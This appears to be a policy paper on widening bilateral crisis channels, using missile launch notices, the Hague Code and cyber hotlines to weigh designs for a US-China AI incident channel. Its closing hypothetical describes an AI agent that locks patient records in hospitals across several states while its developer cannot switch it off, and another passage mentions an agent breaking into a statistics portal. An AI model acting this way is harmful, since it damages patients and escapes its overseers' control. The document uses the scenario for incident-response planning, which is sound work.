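A missile test can look like the start of an attack, especially in the first minutes. Before 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had to announce only some launches, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. The agreement they signed on 31 May 1988 extended this requirement to every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). At least 24 hours beforehand, the launching side must send the planned date, launch area and impact area through the Nuclear Risk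 Reduction Centers.

In June 2000 the two governments tried to go much further. Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock. Each side would report the launches that its own satellites and radars detected, if possible almost as they happened. The centre would start with the two countries' long-range missiles and most of their space rockets, then add shorter-range missiles in a second phase and some launches by other states in a third, including any that might confuse the other side's warning system. Such a centre might have cleared up the alarm over Norway's research rocket in 1995.

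In December the two foreign ministers signed a second memorandum, on giving notice before and after launches. It covered nearly all ballistic missiles with a range or peak altitude of more than 500 kilometres, as well as space rockets.

#### Room for other states

Both plans were meant to include countries beyond the two founders. Under the June text, one of the centre's tasks was to prepare a database for a many-party system of launch notices (White House, *The President's Trip to Europe*, 2000). In July the presidents promised to work out principles for opening the notices to "all interested countries" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2000). When she signed the December memorandum, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the two governments would invite others to take part (International Information Programs, *Albright, Ivanov on Pre-Launch Notification Agreement*,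 2000). American and Russian representatives also presented the memorandum to the OSCE's permanent council.

The June memorandum nevertheless barred each side from passing the other's data to a third state without written consent. Other states could still have joined and exchanged notices of planned launches, while the founders kept the data from warning systems between themselves. Later members would therefore probably have received only the less sensitive launch notices from the start.

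#### Why the joint centre never opened

The memorandum left the governments to settle later which taxes and customs duties applied and who would be liable for damage. They could not begin construction until they had agreed on liability. In about 2001 a Pentagon official, Philip Jamison, said that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction. Fox News reported that he thought the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the governments settled these issues within two months.

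Apparently the same Jamison was still working on the problem in June 2008, as deputy head of an American delegation in Moscow. The U.S. State Department cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) records the discussion. When asked what damage they feared, the Americans suggested an accident in the car park or a drunken visitor destroying the computers. The Russian lawyers provisionally agreed that the two governments would not sue each other but refused to give American contractors the same protection. The leader of the Russian team said the foreign ministry could not justify such immunity to the Russian parliament.

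Tax and liability cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and Russia had agreed on liability for a plutonium disposal programme in 2006, and the Americans were using that text as their model. Alberque and colleagues give more weight to missile defence. The George W. Bush administration cared more about building defences than about sharing warnings, and Russia would not carry out the December memorandum while the United States was pursuing missile defence with NATO in Europe. Talks continued under Barack Obama, but the two governments gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

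The legal dispute probably lasted so long because neither government wanted the centre enough to settle it. But the centre's design also gave them more to dispute. The 1988 notices used existing offices, whereas the joint centre needed a new building in one member's capital, with foreign staff and imported equipment.

#### The Hague Code

The wide agreement that did emerge began separately, with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missile technology. Its members drafted a code of conduct and opened it to all countries in November 2002. It is now called the Hague Code of Conduct and has 145 members. During the drafting, the United States wanted the code's openness measures to build on existing ones such as the 1988 agreement. Russia had proposed a more ambitious rival plan in 1999, with security guarantees and an international monitoring centre,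 but it was too complicated and too closely tied to the dispute over missile defence.

| | 1988 agreement | Plans of 2000 | Hague Code, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2 | 2, with others to follow | 145 |
| Status | Binding, in force | Partly binding, never in operation | Political commitment |
| Launches covered | All ICBMs and SLBMs | Nearly all ballistic missiles above 500 km in range or height, and space rockets | Ballistic missiles and space rockets |
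| Timing | At least 24 hours before | At least 24 hours before, and again within 48 hours afterwards | No minimum |
| Main contents | Date, launch area, impact area | Advance notices, plus detected time, missile class, direction, launch area and impact area | Missile class, launch window, launch area, direction |

The code covers more kinds of rocket than the 1988 agreement but requires less information about each launch. The most important omission is the impact area, which a warning crew can use to confirm that a missile is not coming towards them, though the launch direction is a partial substitute.

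Members have also given less notice than the code suggests. The United States withheld its notices while it waited for the 2000 plans to take effect, which they never did. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. For about two years, neither of the two leading missile powers sent notices under the code. The United States began in 2010, partly to encourage Russia to resume, according to Fox News' *US agrees to notify other nations before launching ballistic missiles, satellites*. In a note to members, quoted by Arab News, it promised notices for "the majority of" its ICBM and SLBM launches, whereas the 1988 agreement entitled Russia to notice of all of them.

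Launch notices under the 1988 agreement continued even after Russia suspended New START. Russia also notified the United States before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow two-party agreements on launches have lasted best. That seems right for the United States and Russia, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Most compliance information is confidential, so they treat the absence of accusations as a sign that the 1988 agreement is working, yet they say a similar absence makes compliance with the Hague Code impossible to judge.

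China is the most important country outside the code. Chinese officials say that established missile powers wrote it to suit themselves and that the subject belongs at the UN. Yet in 2009 China agreed to exchange launch notices with Russia. Their agreement is narrower than the American-Soviet one, because it covers only launches in the other's direction and lets two a year go unannounced. A two-party format can therefore suit China better than a wide one, but China has no standing agreement of this kind with the United States. It did notify Washington and several other governments before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

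### Cyber contacts

Contact lists for cyber incidents show how a regional arrangement can be a step between a two-state arrangement and a global one. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a cyber hotline and began to exchange cyber notices through their Centers. That December the OSCE's 57 states, including both countries, agreed to name national contacts for cyber incidents. The OSCE had begun its own negotiations in 2012, before the hotline was set up, so the two arrangements developed in parallel and neither clearly caused the other.

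The spread from regions to the UN is easier to trace, because the founders of the 2024 UN directory drew on regional lists. Dominioni counted how often governments mentioned regional bodies when they discussed confidence-building measures between 2021 and 2025. The European Union came up 123 times, the OSCE 81, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations 72 and the Organization of American States 65. Officials from these regions could describe how their own lists worked, which made a global directory seem less risky.

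OSCE states had a list of contacts on paper for seven years before they made serious use of it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that in 2020 the United States and its OSCE partners first used their system for sharing information about who was behind a cyber incident. This followed the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers had slipped malicious code into widely used software.

### How the cases compare

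| Starting point | Years to widen | New members | Content lost | Two-party core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 3 to France, 4 to Britain | None on the original line; 16 further hotlines agreed | Varies by pair | In place |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972, copied | 14 to Britain | 11 NATO states; also Japan, South Korea and others | Little | In force |
| The same agreement, as a model for the 2014 naval code | 42 | Pacific navies, including China's | Binding force, encounters between aircraft | In force |
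| START I, 1991, inherited | 1 to sign, 3 to take effect | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | None | Treaty expired in 2009; US-Russian Centers remain |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987, reused | Less than 10 | More than 50 partners of the US Center, under separate agreements | None from the original link | In operation |
| Launch notices, 1988 | 14 | 143 in the Hague Code besides the United States and Russia | Binding force, impact area, minimum notice | In force |
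| Cyber line, 2013 | Less than 1 to the OSCE, 11 to the UN | 55 in the OSCE, more than 120 in the UN directory | Direct line between the two governments | Unclear |

New states lost least when the founders needed something from them, as with Ukraine, which had nuclear weapons, and Britain and France, whose ships met Soviet ships at sea. States lost most when an agreement was open to everyone, because its drafters had to find terms that reluctant governments would accept. The theory of starting with a few committed members predicts a similar pattern, but it also predicts that later members will accept the founders' demanding rules. They did so with START I but not with launch notices.

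Extending two-party arrangements to other states did no obvious damage to the original arrangements. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that other states would spoil a US-China channel, but the evidence is limited because the newcomers almost always used a different line or signed a different text. None of these cases shows what would happen if a third government could send messages on a line built by two rivals.

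### The failures nobody recorded

The table makes adding members look easier than it is, because failed attempts leave fewer records. The joint centre is an exception, documented by a published memorandum and a leaked cable. In 1971 American officials considered proposing risk reduction measures to all five of the main nuclear powers, but dropped the idea because they thought China would feel pressured. The Soviet Union proposed five-power talks anyway and China refused. Historians know this only because the United States later released the documents. If a government privately suggested adding a third member to a hotline and was refused, there may be no record of it.

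If failed attempts to extend two-party arrangements are recorded less often than successful ones, the success rate will look higher than it was. Suppose governments tried to extend 20 arrangements to other states and succeeded with 5. If every success left a record but only one failure in five did, a historian would find 5 successes and 3 failures, an apparent success rate of 63% rather than the true 25%.

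The dates are a further reason for caution. Most of the naval copies, the inherited treaties and much of the Centers' new work date from 1986 to 1997, when relations between Moscow and the West were mostly improving. Later plans that depended on close cooperation did worse. For example, NATO and Russia built a system for sharing air traffic data, with centres in Warsaw and Moscow, and declared it ready for use in 2011, but abandoned it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. The naval code of 2014 and the UN cyber directory show that governments can still widen an arrangement when the great powers are on bad terms, but both are voluntary.

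## How could a US-China AI channel take in other states?

The American and Chinese governments describe their channel as bilateral. According to KJZZ, Trump told reporters in November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". Elmgren and Koh would leave room for "broader participation as conditions allow", but do not propose any conditions. Other states could join through at least five designs, most of which the two governments could combine. Neither government has publicly proposed any of them.

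| Design | Who decides on new members | Who sees what | Needed in the first agreement | Can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accession clause | The founders, or all members by vote | New members see what the founders see | Who may apply, entry conditions, voting rule | Which states join, and when |
| Core group with a wider circle | The core | The core sees full notices, the circle sees short alerts | An alert format and a deadline for sending alerts | Who belongs to the circle |
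| Duty to warn | Nobody, because membership stays at two | Affected states see what they need to protect themselves | The meaning of "affected", a deadline, permission to pass on facts | Contact lists |
| Separate lines, one message format | Each pair of governments | Only the two governments on each line | A published format, and no promise of exclusivity | Every other line |
| Relay office | The states that run the office | The recipients, and the office if it can read messages | Permission for a third party to carry messages | Host, budget, staff |

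### An accession clause

An accession clause makes newcomers full members, so its entry conditions must cover everything that might worry the founders. A state might have to keep a point of contact on duty at all hours, pass ping tests for six months, require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and protect other members' messages under its secrecy laws.

The voting rule matters as much as the conditions. Suppose every existing member must approve each newcomer, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so. A candidate would have a 90% chance of admission with 2 existing members, 60% with 10 and 36% with 20. The real decline would probably be slower because allies tend to vote together, but a channel that requires unanimity would still be harder to join as it grew.

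The United States and China could keep the decision on new members for themselves, but then each could block states aligned with the other. A similar standoff kept many countries out of the United Nations until 1955, when its members admitted 16 as a package. Washington and Beijing might also end up admitting new members in pairs.

A membership clause that mentions only "states" would leave out the European Union, whose AI Office already receives incident reports, and Taiwan, which the World Trade Organization admitted as a "separate customs territory". A broader word such as "participants" would leave room for both, although China could still object to Taiwan joining.

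### A core group with a wider circle

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed levels of membership for a network of government bodies that test advanced AI. Core members would have established institutes, vote on decisions and see everything the network shares. Associates, whose work on AI safety is just beginning, would see selected material and join working groups without a vote. Observers, which could include companies and universities as well as governments, would contribute to particular projects. A country with a strong institute could still be an associate if it had weak cybersecurity or bad relations with the core members.

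In an incident channel, the United States and China could exchange full notices, while a group of other states would receive a short alert with internet addresses to block, warning signs to look for and an office to call. The alert would leave out how the model works and any unrepaired software flaws. These states should also be able to send reports to the two countries, because a hospital in Australia may notice a faulty AI agent before its developer does.

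The main weakness of this arrangement is that the United States and China decide when other states receive alerts. If the two rivals have to agree on every alert, an argument over one sentence could delay it for a day. Their first agreement could let each country release alerts about its own incidents without the other's approval. It could also make release automatic after, say, two hours unless the sender records a reason for waiting. The two countries can decide later which other states receive alerts, since adding a recipient exposes very little.

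### A duty to warn

Under this design, the United States and China each promise to alert any other state if an incident has harmed it or may harm it. The nuclear accident convention already requires its members to do this for states outside it. If the channel is voluntary, the promise would be political rather than legally binding.

"Affected" has to cover the state that hosts the servers an agent is running on, even if its own networks have not suffered.

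Rules are harder to write for information that one founder has received from the other. Suppose China tells the United States about a faulty Chinese agent, and American officials see from the notice that hospitals in Japan are exposed. Intelligence services usually forbid a recipient to pass a message on without the sender's consent, and the plans for a US-Russian missile-launch centre contained the same restriction. China might delay its consent for reasons unrelated to the hospitals. The agreement could therefore let either side immediately pass on a few protective facts, such as addresses to block, affected software versions and signs of infection, while still requiring consent for everything else.

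Either government could adopt much of this duty alone. The United States can warn Brazil about an American AI agent without China's permission, unless it has promised China to keep everything on the channel secret.

### Separate lines with one message format

The United States could set up further lines with Britain, India and Japan, and China could do the same with Russia and Singapore. Every pair would use the same template, and no government would have to approve a line between two others. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing the template from the OECD's reporting framework, the AI Incident Database (a public collection of incident reports), and a framework for classifying AI harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

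The founders would have to publish the template and define its terms, even if they kept their threshold for sending a notice private. Each incident would also need the same reference number on every line. Otherwise, if Washington and Beijing both notified Japan of the same incident, Japan could think that two agents were loose. The larger problem is that each government decides whether to pass a warning on, so a state might receive it late or not at all.

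### A relay office

A neutral office could carry messages between governments that are not speaking to each other, and send one alert to many states. If it forwards encrypted messages that it cannot read, it has little to leak, but it cannot notice when two reports describe the same agent. Letting staff read the messages would allow them to match reports, translate them and suggest who else should know, but the office would then have far more to leak. The founders could begin with encrypted forwarding and let senders mark particular messages for the staff to read.

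Adan and colleagues suggested that their network's secretariat have permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating places for others. China would hardly regard that as neutral. A US-China channel would need to be hosted by an existing UN office or by a country on working terms with both governments, perhaps Singapore. Disputes over tax and liability contributed to the failure of the missile-launch centre, so the founders would do well to start without a new building and leave these questions until they want an office.

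### Which states might come next?

The founders could choose new members by asking which states build frontier AI, host large amounts of computing power, have nuclear weapons or are likely to be harmed. These tests select quite different countries.

A state whose companies build very capable models will have incidents to report. In 2024 Adan and colleagues named the United Arab Emirates and China among the countries developing AI close to the frontier. Britain and France would also have a claim to membership, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Mistral is French. DeepMind's parent company is American, however, so London and Washington might each expect the other to send the notice. Under a simple rule, whichever government can order the system shut down would send the first message.

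If a developer loses control of an agent, the state where it is running may be the only one able to stop it. Total computing capacity is a poor test of which states to include, since a small data centre can run a harmful agent. A better test is whether a state's officials can get a cloud company to stop a particular customer's programs within a few hours. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which may leave fewer host states to consider if he follows through. KJZZ's report does not explain how he would enforce this, and companies from other countries could still rent out servers.

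If the United States and China chose new members on the basis of nuclear weapons, Russia would come first. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their joint text, published in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text does not mention AI or set up any means of communication. But Xi called for regular high-level meetings, open channels of communication and early consultation on sensitive issues, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*.

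Xi's proposals leave room for a three-way line on AI, but the nuclear talks may be a bad place to negotiate one. China has little incentive to accept the arms limits that Trump wants, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Tying an AI line to those talks could delay it for years while the three governments settle a dispute about missiles. They could more easily agree to tell one another immediately if an AI incident affects nuclear command or early-warning systems. Britain, France, India and Pakistan would have good reason to want the same promise.

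Admitting likely victims would produce the longest list of members, because any country with computers in its hospitals could be on it. Past incidents would not have helped anyone predict that an agent would break into an Australian statistics portal. This test cannot keep membership small, but it supports sending alerts widely.

A more useful question would be what could go wrong in an incident if a particular state were missing. The other states may not know what the agent is doing without the developer's state, or be able to stop it without the host state. Both of those states need a line for exchanging detailed messages at any hour. A state that is only a victim needs a prompt alert and an office it can contact with questions, which a wider group or a duty to warn can provide. Nuclear powers also need quick access to one another's leaders, which a desk for technical notices cannot provide.

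### Bodies that could carry a wider channel

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. It concludes that crises speed up the use of existing institutions and procedures but rarely create new ones. In the financial crisis, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 took charge. After WannaCry, Britain strengthened its own arrangements for cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a ready mechanism to act.

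Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and there are exceptions, such as the Washington-Moscow hotline. Having an institution is also not enough, as COVID-19 showed, because the World Health Organization had too little power. Still, even the nuclear accident convention had a forerunner in guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1985, the year before Chernobyl. If the pattern holds for AI, governments in a crisis will use the US-China channel largely as it stands, so a vague promise to widen it later would help much less than a few working provisions at the start.

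Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance and keeping them ready. For example, the United States led the drafting of an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. The founders of the AI channel could likewise write an annex on warning other states and leave it dormant until one of them activates it. The annex would set a fixed purpose and message format, with separate parts for hospitals, power grids or banks so that officials could use only what an incident required. The founders would need to rehearse it, because an unused annex can go out of date.

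#### The testing institutes

The network that Adan and colleagues wrote about has the most relevant expertise. Its initial members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Members jointly tested AI agents in 2025, and in February 2026 the network published points of agreement on automated testing.

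The institutes' staff could understand a technical notice, but the network has no publicly known role in emergencies, and China was not among its initial members. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal crisis duties and the money to carry them out. These duties could conflict with the institutes' testing work, which often depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to cooperate if they know an institute will share its results more widely. Keeping the staff who handle alerts separate from those who test models would ease that concern.

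China could meanwhile pass alerts to the 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States and China would then each alert a group of other states without having to join the other's organisation. But countries outside both groups would receive no alerts, and the two groups would lose contact with each other if Washington and Beijing stopped talking.

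#### Wider organisations

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's office for digital and emerging technology could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. It could reuse the contacts in the UN cyber directory and start without a new treaty. If an incident froze payments, the Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis, and it brings together financial authorities from the United States, China and other large economies. The Board would be little help if an incident hit a hospital, where the natural partner is FIRST, a worldwide association of computer emergency teams with members in both the United States and China.

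All these bodies could handle the same message if they used a common format. The OECD's framework, published in February 2025, proposes information that countries can record in compatible ways, and they can adapt the rest to their own rules. It does not include a list of contacts, a deadline or a route for urgent messages.

China's absence from the OECD need not prevent it from using the format. A report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends drawing on the OECD's framework. Scholars in Beijing and Cambridge jointly led the report, which suggests common fields for what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of harm. It shows that specialists in China can work with the format, though it is not a statement of the Chinese government's position.

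### How ready are other states?

The same report assesses 24 countries, including the United States, China, Australia, Brazil, India and Ethiopia, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. It counts a country as having "relatively stable arrangements" for a task if the country receives one of the top two of five grades.

| Task | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
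| Monitoring AI risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and standards | 14 |
| Exchanging warnings and cases across borders, and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting odd behaviour | 6 |

Most of these governments watch for AI risks and attend international meetings, but few have practised warning one another. To reach the required grade for cross-border warnings, a country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. It must also have signed an information-sharing arrangement that covers AI, or issued a joint notice or guidance with a foreign institution. The grade for incident reporting requires an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of handling a real case, but neither grade measures whether anyone would answer a message at night.

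The counts could be misleading in either direction. The researchers credit France, Germany and Italy with EU law, so one set of rules could account for up to three of the six countries that do well on reporting. But a secret arrangement between intelligence allies would earn no credit. The researchers also chose countries partly for the public information available, and they caution against applying the results to others. Many of the states they left out are probably less prepared.

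If an accession clause required good grades in both reporting and cross-border warnings, at most six of the 24 countries could join, and possibly none, because the six with good grades in one area may not be among the seven with good grades in the other. The founders could instead admit a state once its point of contact had passed some tests and give it, say, two years to adopt a reporting law, since a country can use a warning without one.

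The United States and China could invite other governments to AI exercises before admitting them to the channel, without showing them any real messages. These exercises could resemble Polaris II, a simulation that the World Internet Conference points to. The World Health Organization ran it with several countries in April 2026 to test how information and staff would move between them in an outbreak.

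### One incident under three designs

Suppose a company in state A builds an AI agent and licenses a copy to a customer, who runs it on rented servers in state B. The agent starts locking patient records in hospitals in states C, D and E. The company receives the agent's activity logs but cannot switch it off. States A and C are rivals and have a two-party channel.

The times below run from the first disrupted hospital. All of them are assumptions:

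- The agent disrupts two hospitals an hour in each of C, D and E until that state blocks it or B shuts down the servers.
- The company notices after 6 hours and tells A's government after 8. A sends its first notice after 10.
- A point of contact on the channel reads a notice within 30 minutes. Blocking the agent then takes a state one hour, and shutting down the servers takes B two.
- With a duty to warn, A alerts B, D and E after 12 hours, through offices that have not practised. The alerts take four more hours to reach people who can act.
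- Without a channel or a duty to warn, A's messages take 24 hours to reach the right people. Investigators in D and E, working alone, block the agent after 24 hours.

| | Closed pair (A and C) | Pair with a duty to warn | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| C learns what is happening | 10.5 hours | 10.5 hours | 10.5 hours |
| D and E can act on a warning | 34 hours, after they have already blocked the agent | 16 hours | 10.5 hours |
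| B can act on a warning | 34 hours | 16 hours | 10.5 hours |
| B shuts down the servers | 36 hours | 18 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Hospitals disrupted | 119 | 91 | 69 |
| Who receives the technical details | A and C | A and C; the others get protective facts | Every member, unless A limits them |

Within half an hour of A's notice, C learns that its rival is not attacking it, so the closed pair serves its main purpose. But D and E can see only that the damage is coming from servers in B, so they may accuse B, whose government does not yet know that the agent exists.

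The choice of partner can matter more than the number of members. If A's closed channel were with B instead of C, B would shut down the servers after 12.5 hours, and the agent would disrupt 75 hospitals, almost as few as with the open network. But C would get no explanation from A until hour 34 and might decide it was under attack.

The warning to B also protects victims that nobody has identified. Suppose the duty to warn applies, but A does not realise that the agent has reached E. The shutdown in B still stops the damage in E after 18 hours, six hours before E's own investigators would have stopped it, and saves 12 hospitals.

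In all three designs, the agent has disrupted 60 hospitals by the time A sends its notice. If the company and A's government together were four hours faster, 67 hospitals would end up disrupted under the pair with a duty to warn, slightly fewer than under the open network at the original speed.

The open network's result also assumes that everybody answers. If B, C, D and E each had an 82% chance of answering, like the states in the UN cyber directory's test, and answered independently, all four would answer only 45% of the time. A single failure might not be serious, though. If D's contact were asleep, B's shutdown would still protect D after 12.5 hours, but two more hospitals would be affected.

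The WannaCry attack suggests that delays of hours are realistic and matter. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice did not reach them in time, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a domain name. A government channel would therefore also need a quick way to reach people outside government who might know how to stop an AI agent.

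The three designs expose different information. In the closed pair, A gives the agent's technical details to C, its rival. Under a duty to warn, B also learns which customer rented the servers, and D and E learn which addresses to block. An open network could do the most harm if A described an unrepaired flaw in hospital software to every member, since a leak would help criminals attack hospitals that the agent had not reached. A could limit the danger by sending everyone only the addresses to block and giving the customer's name to B alone.
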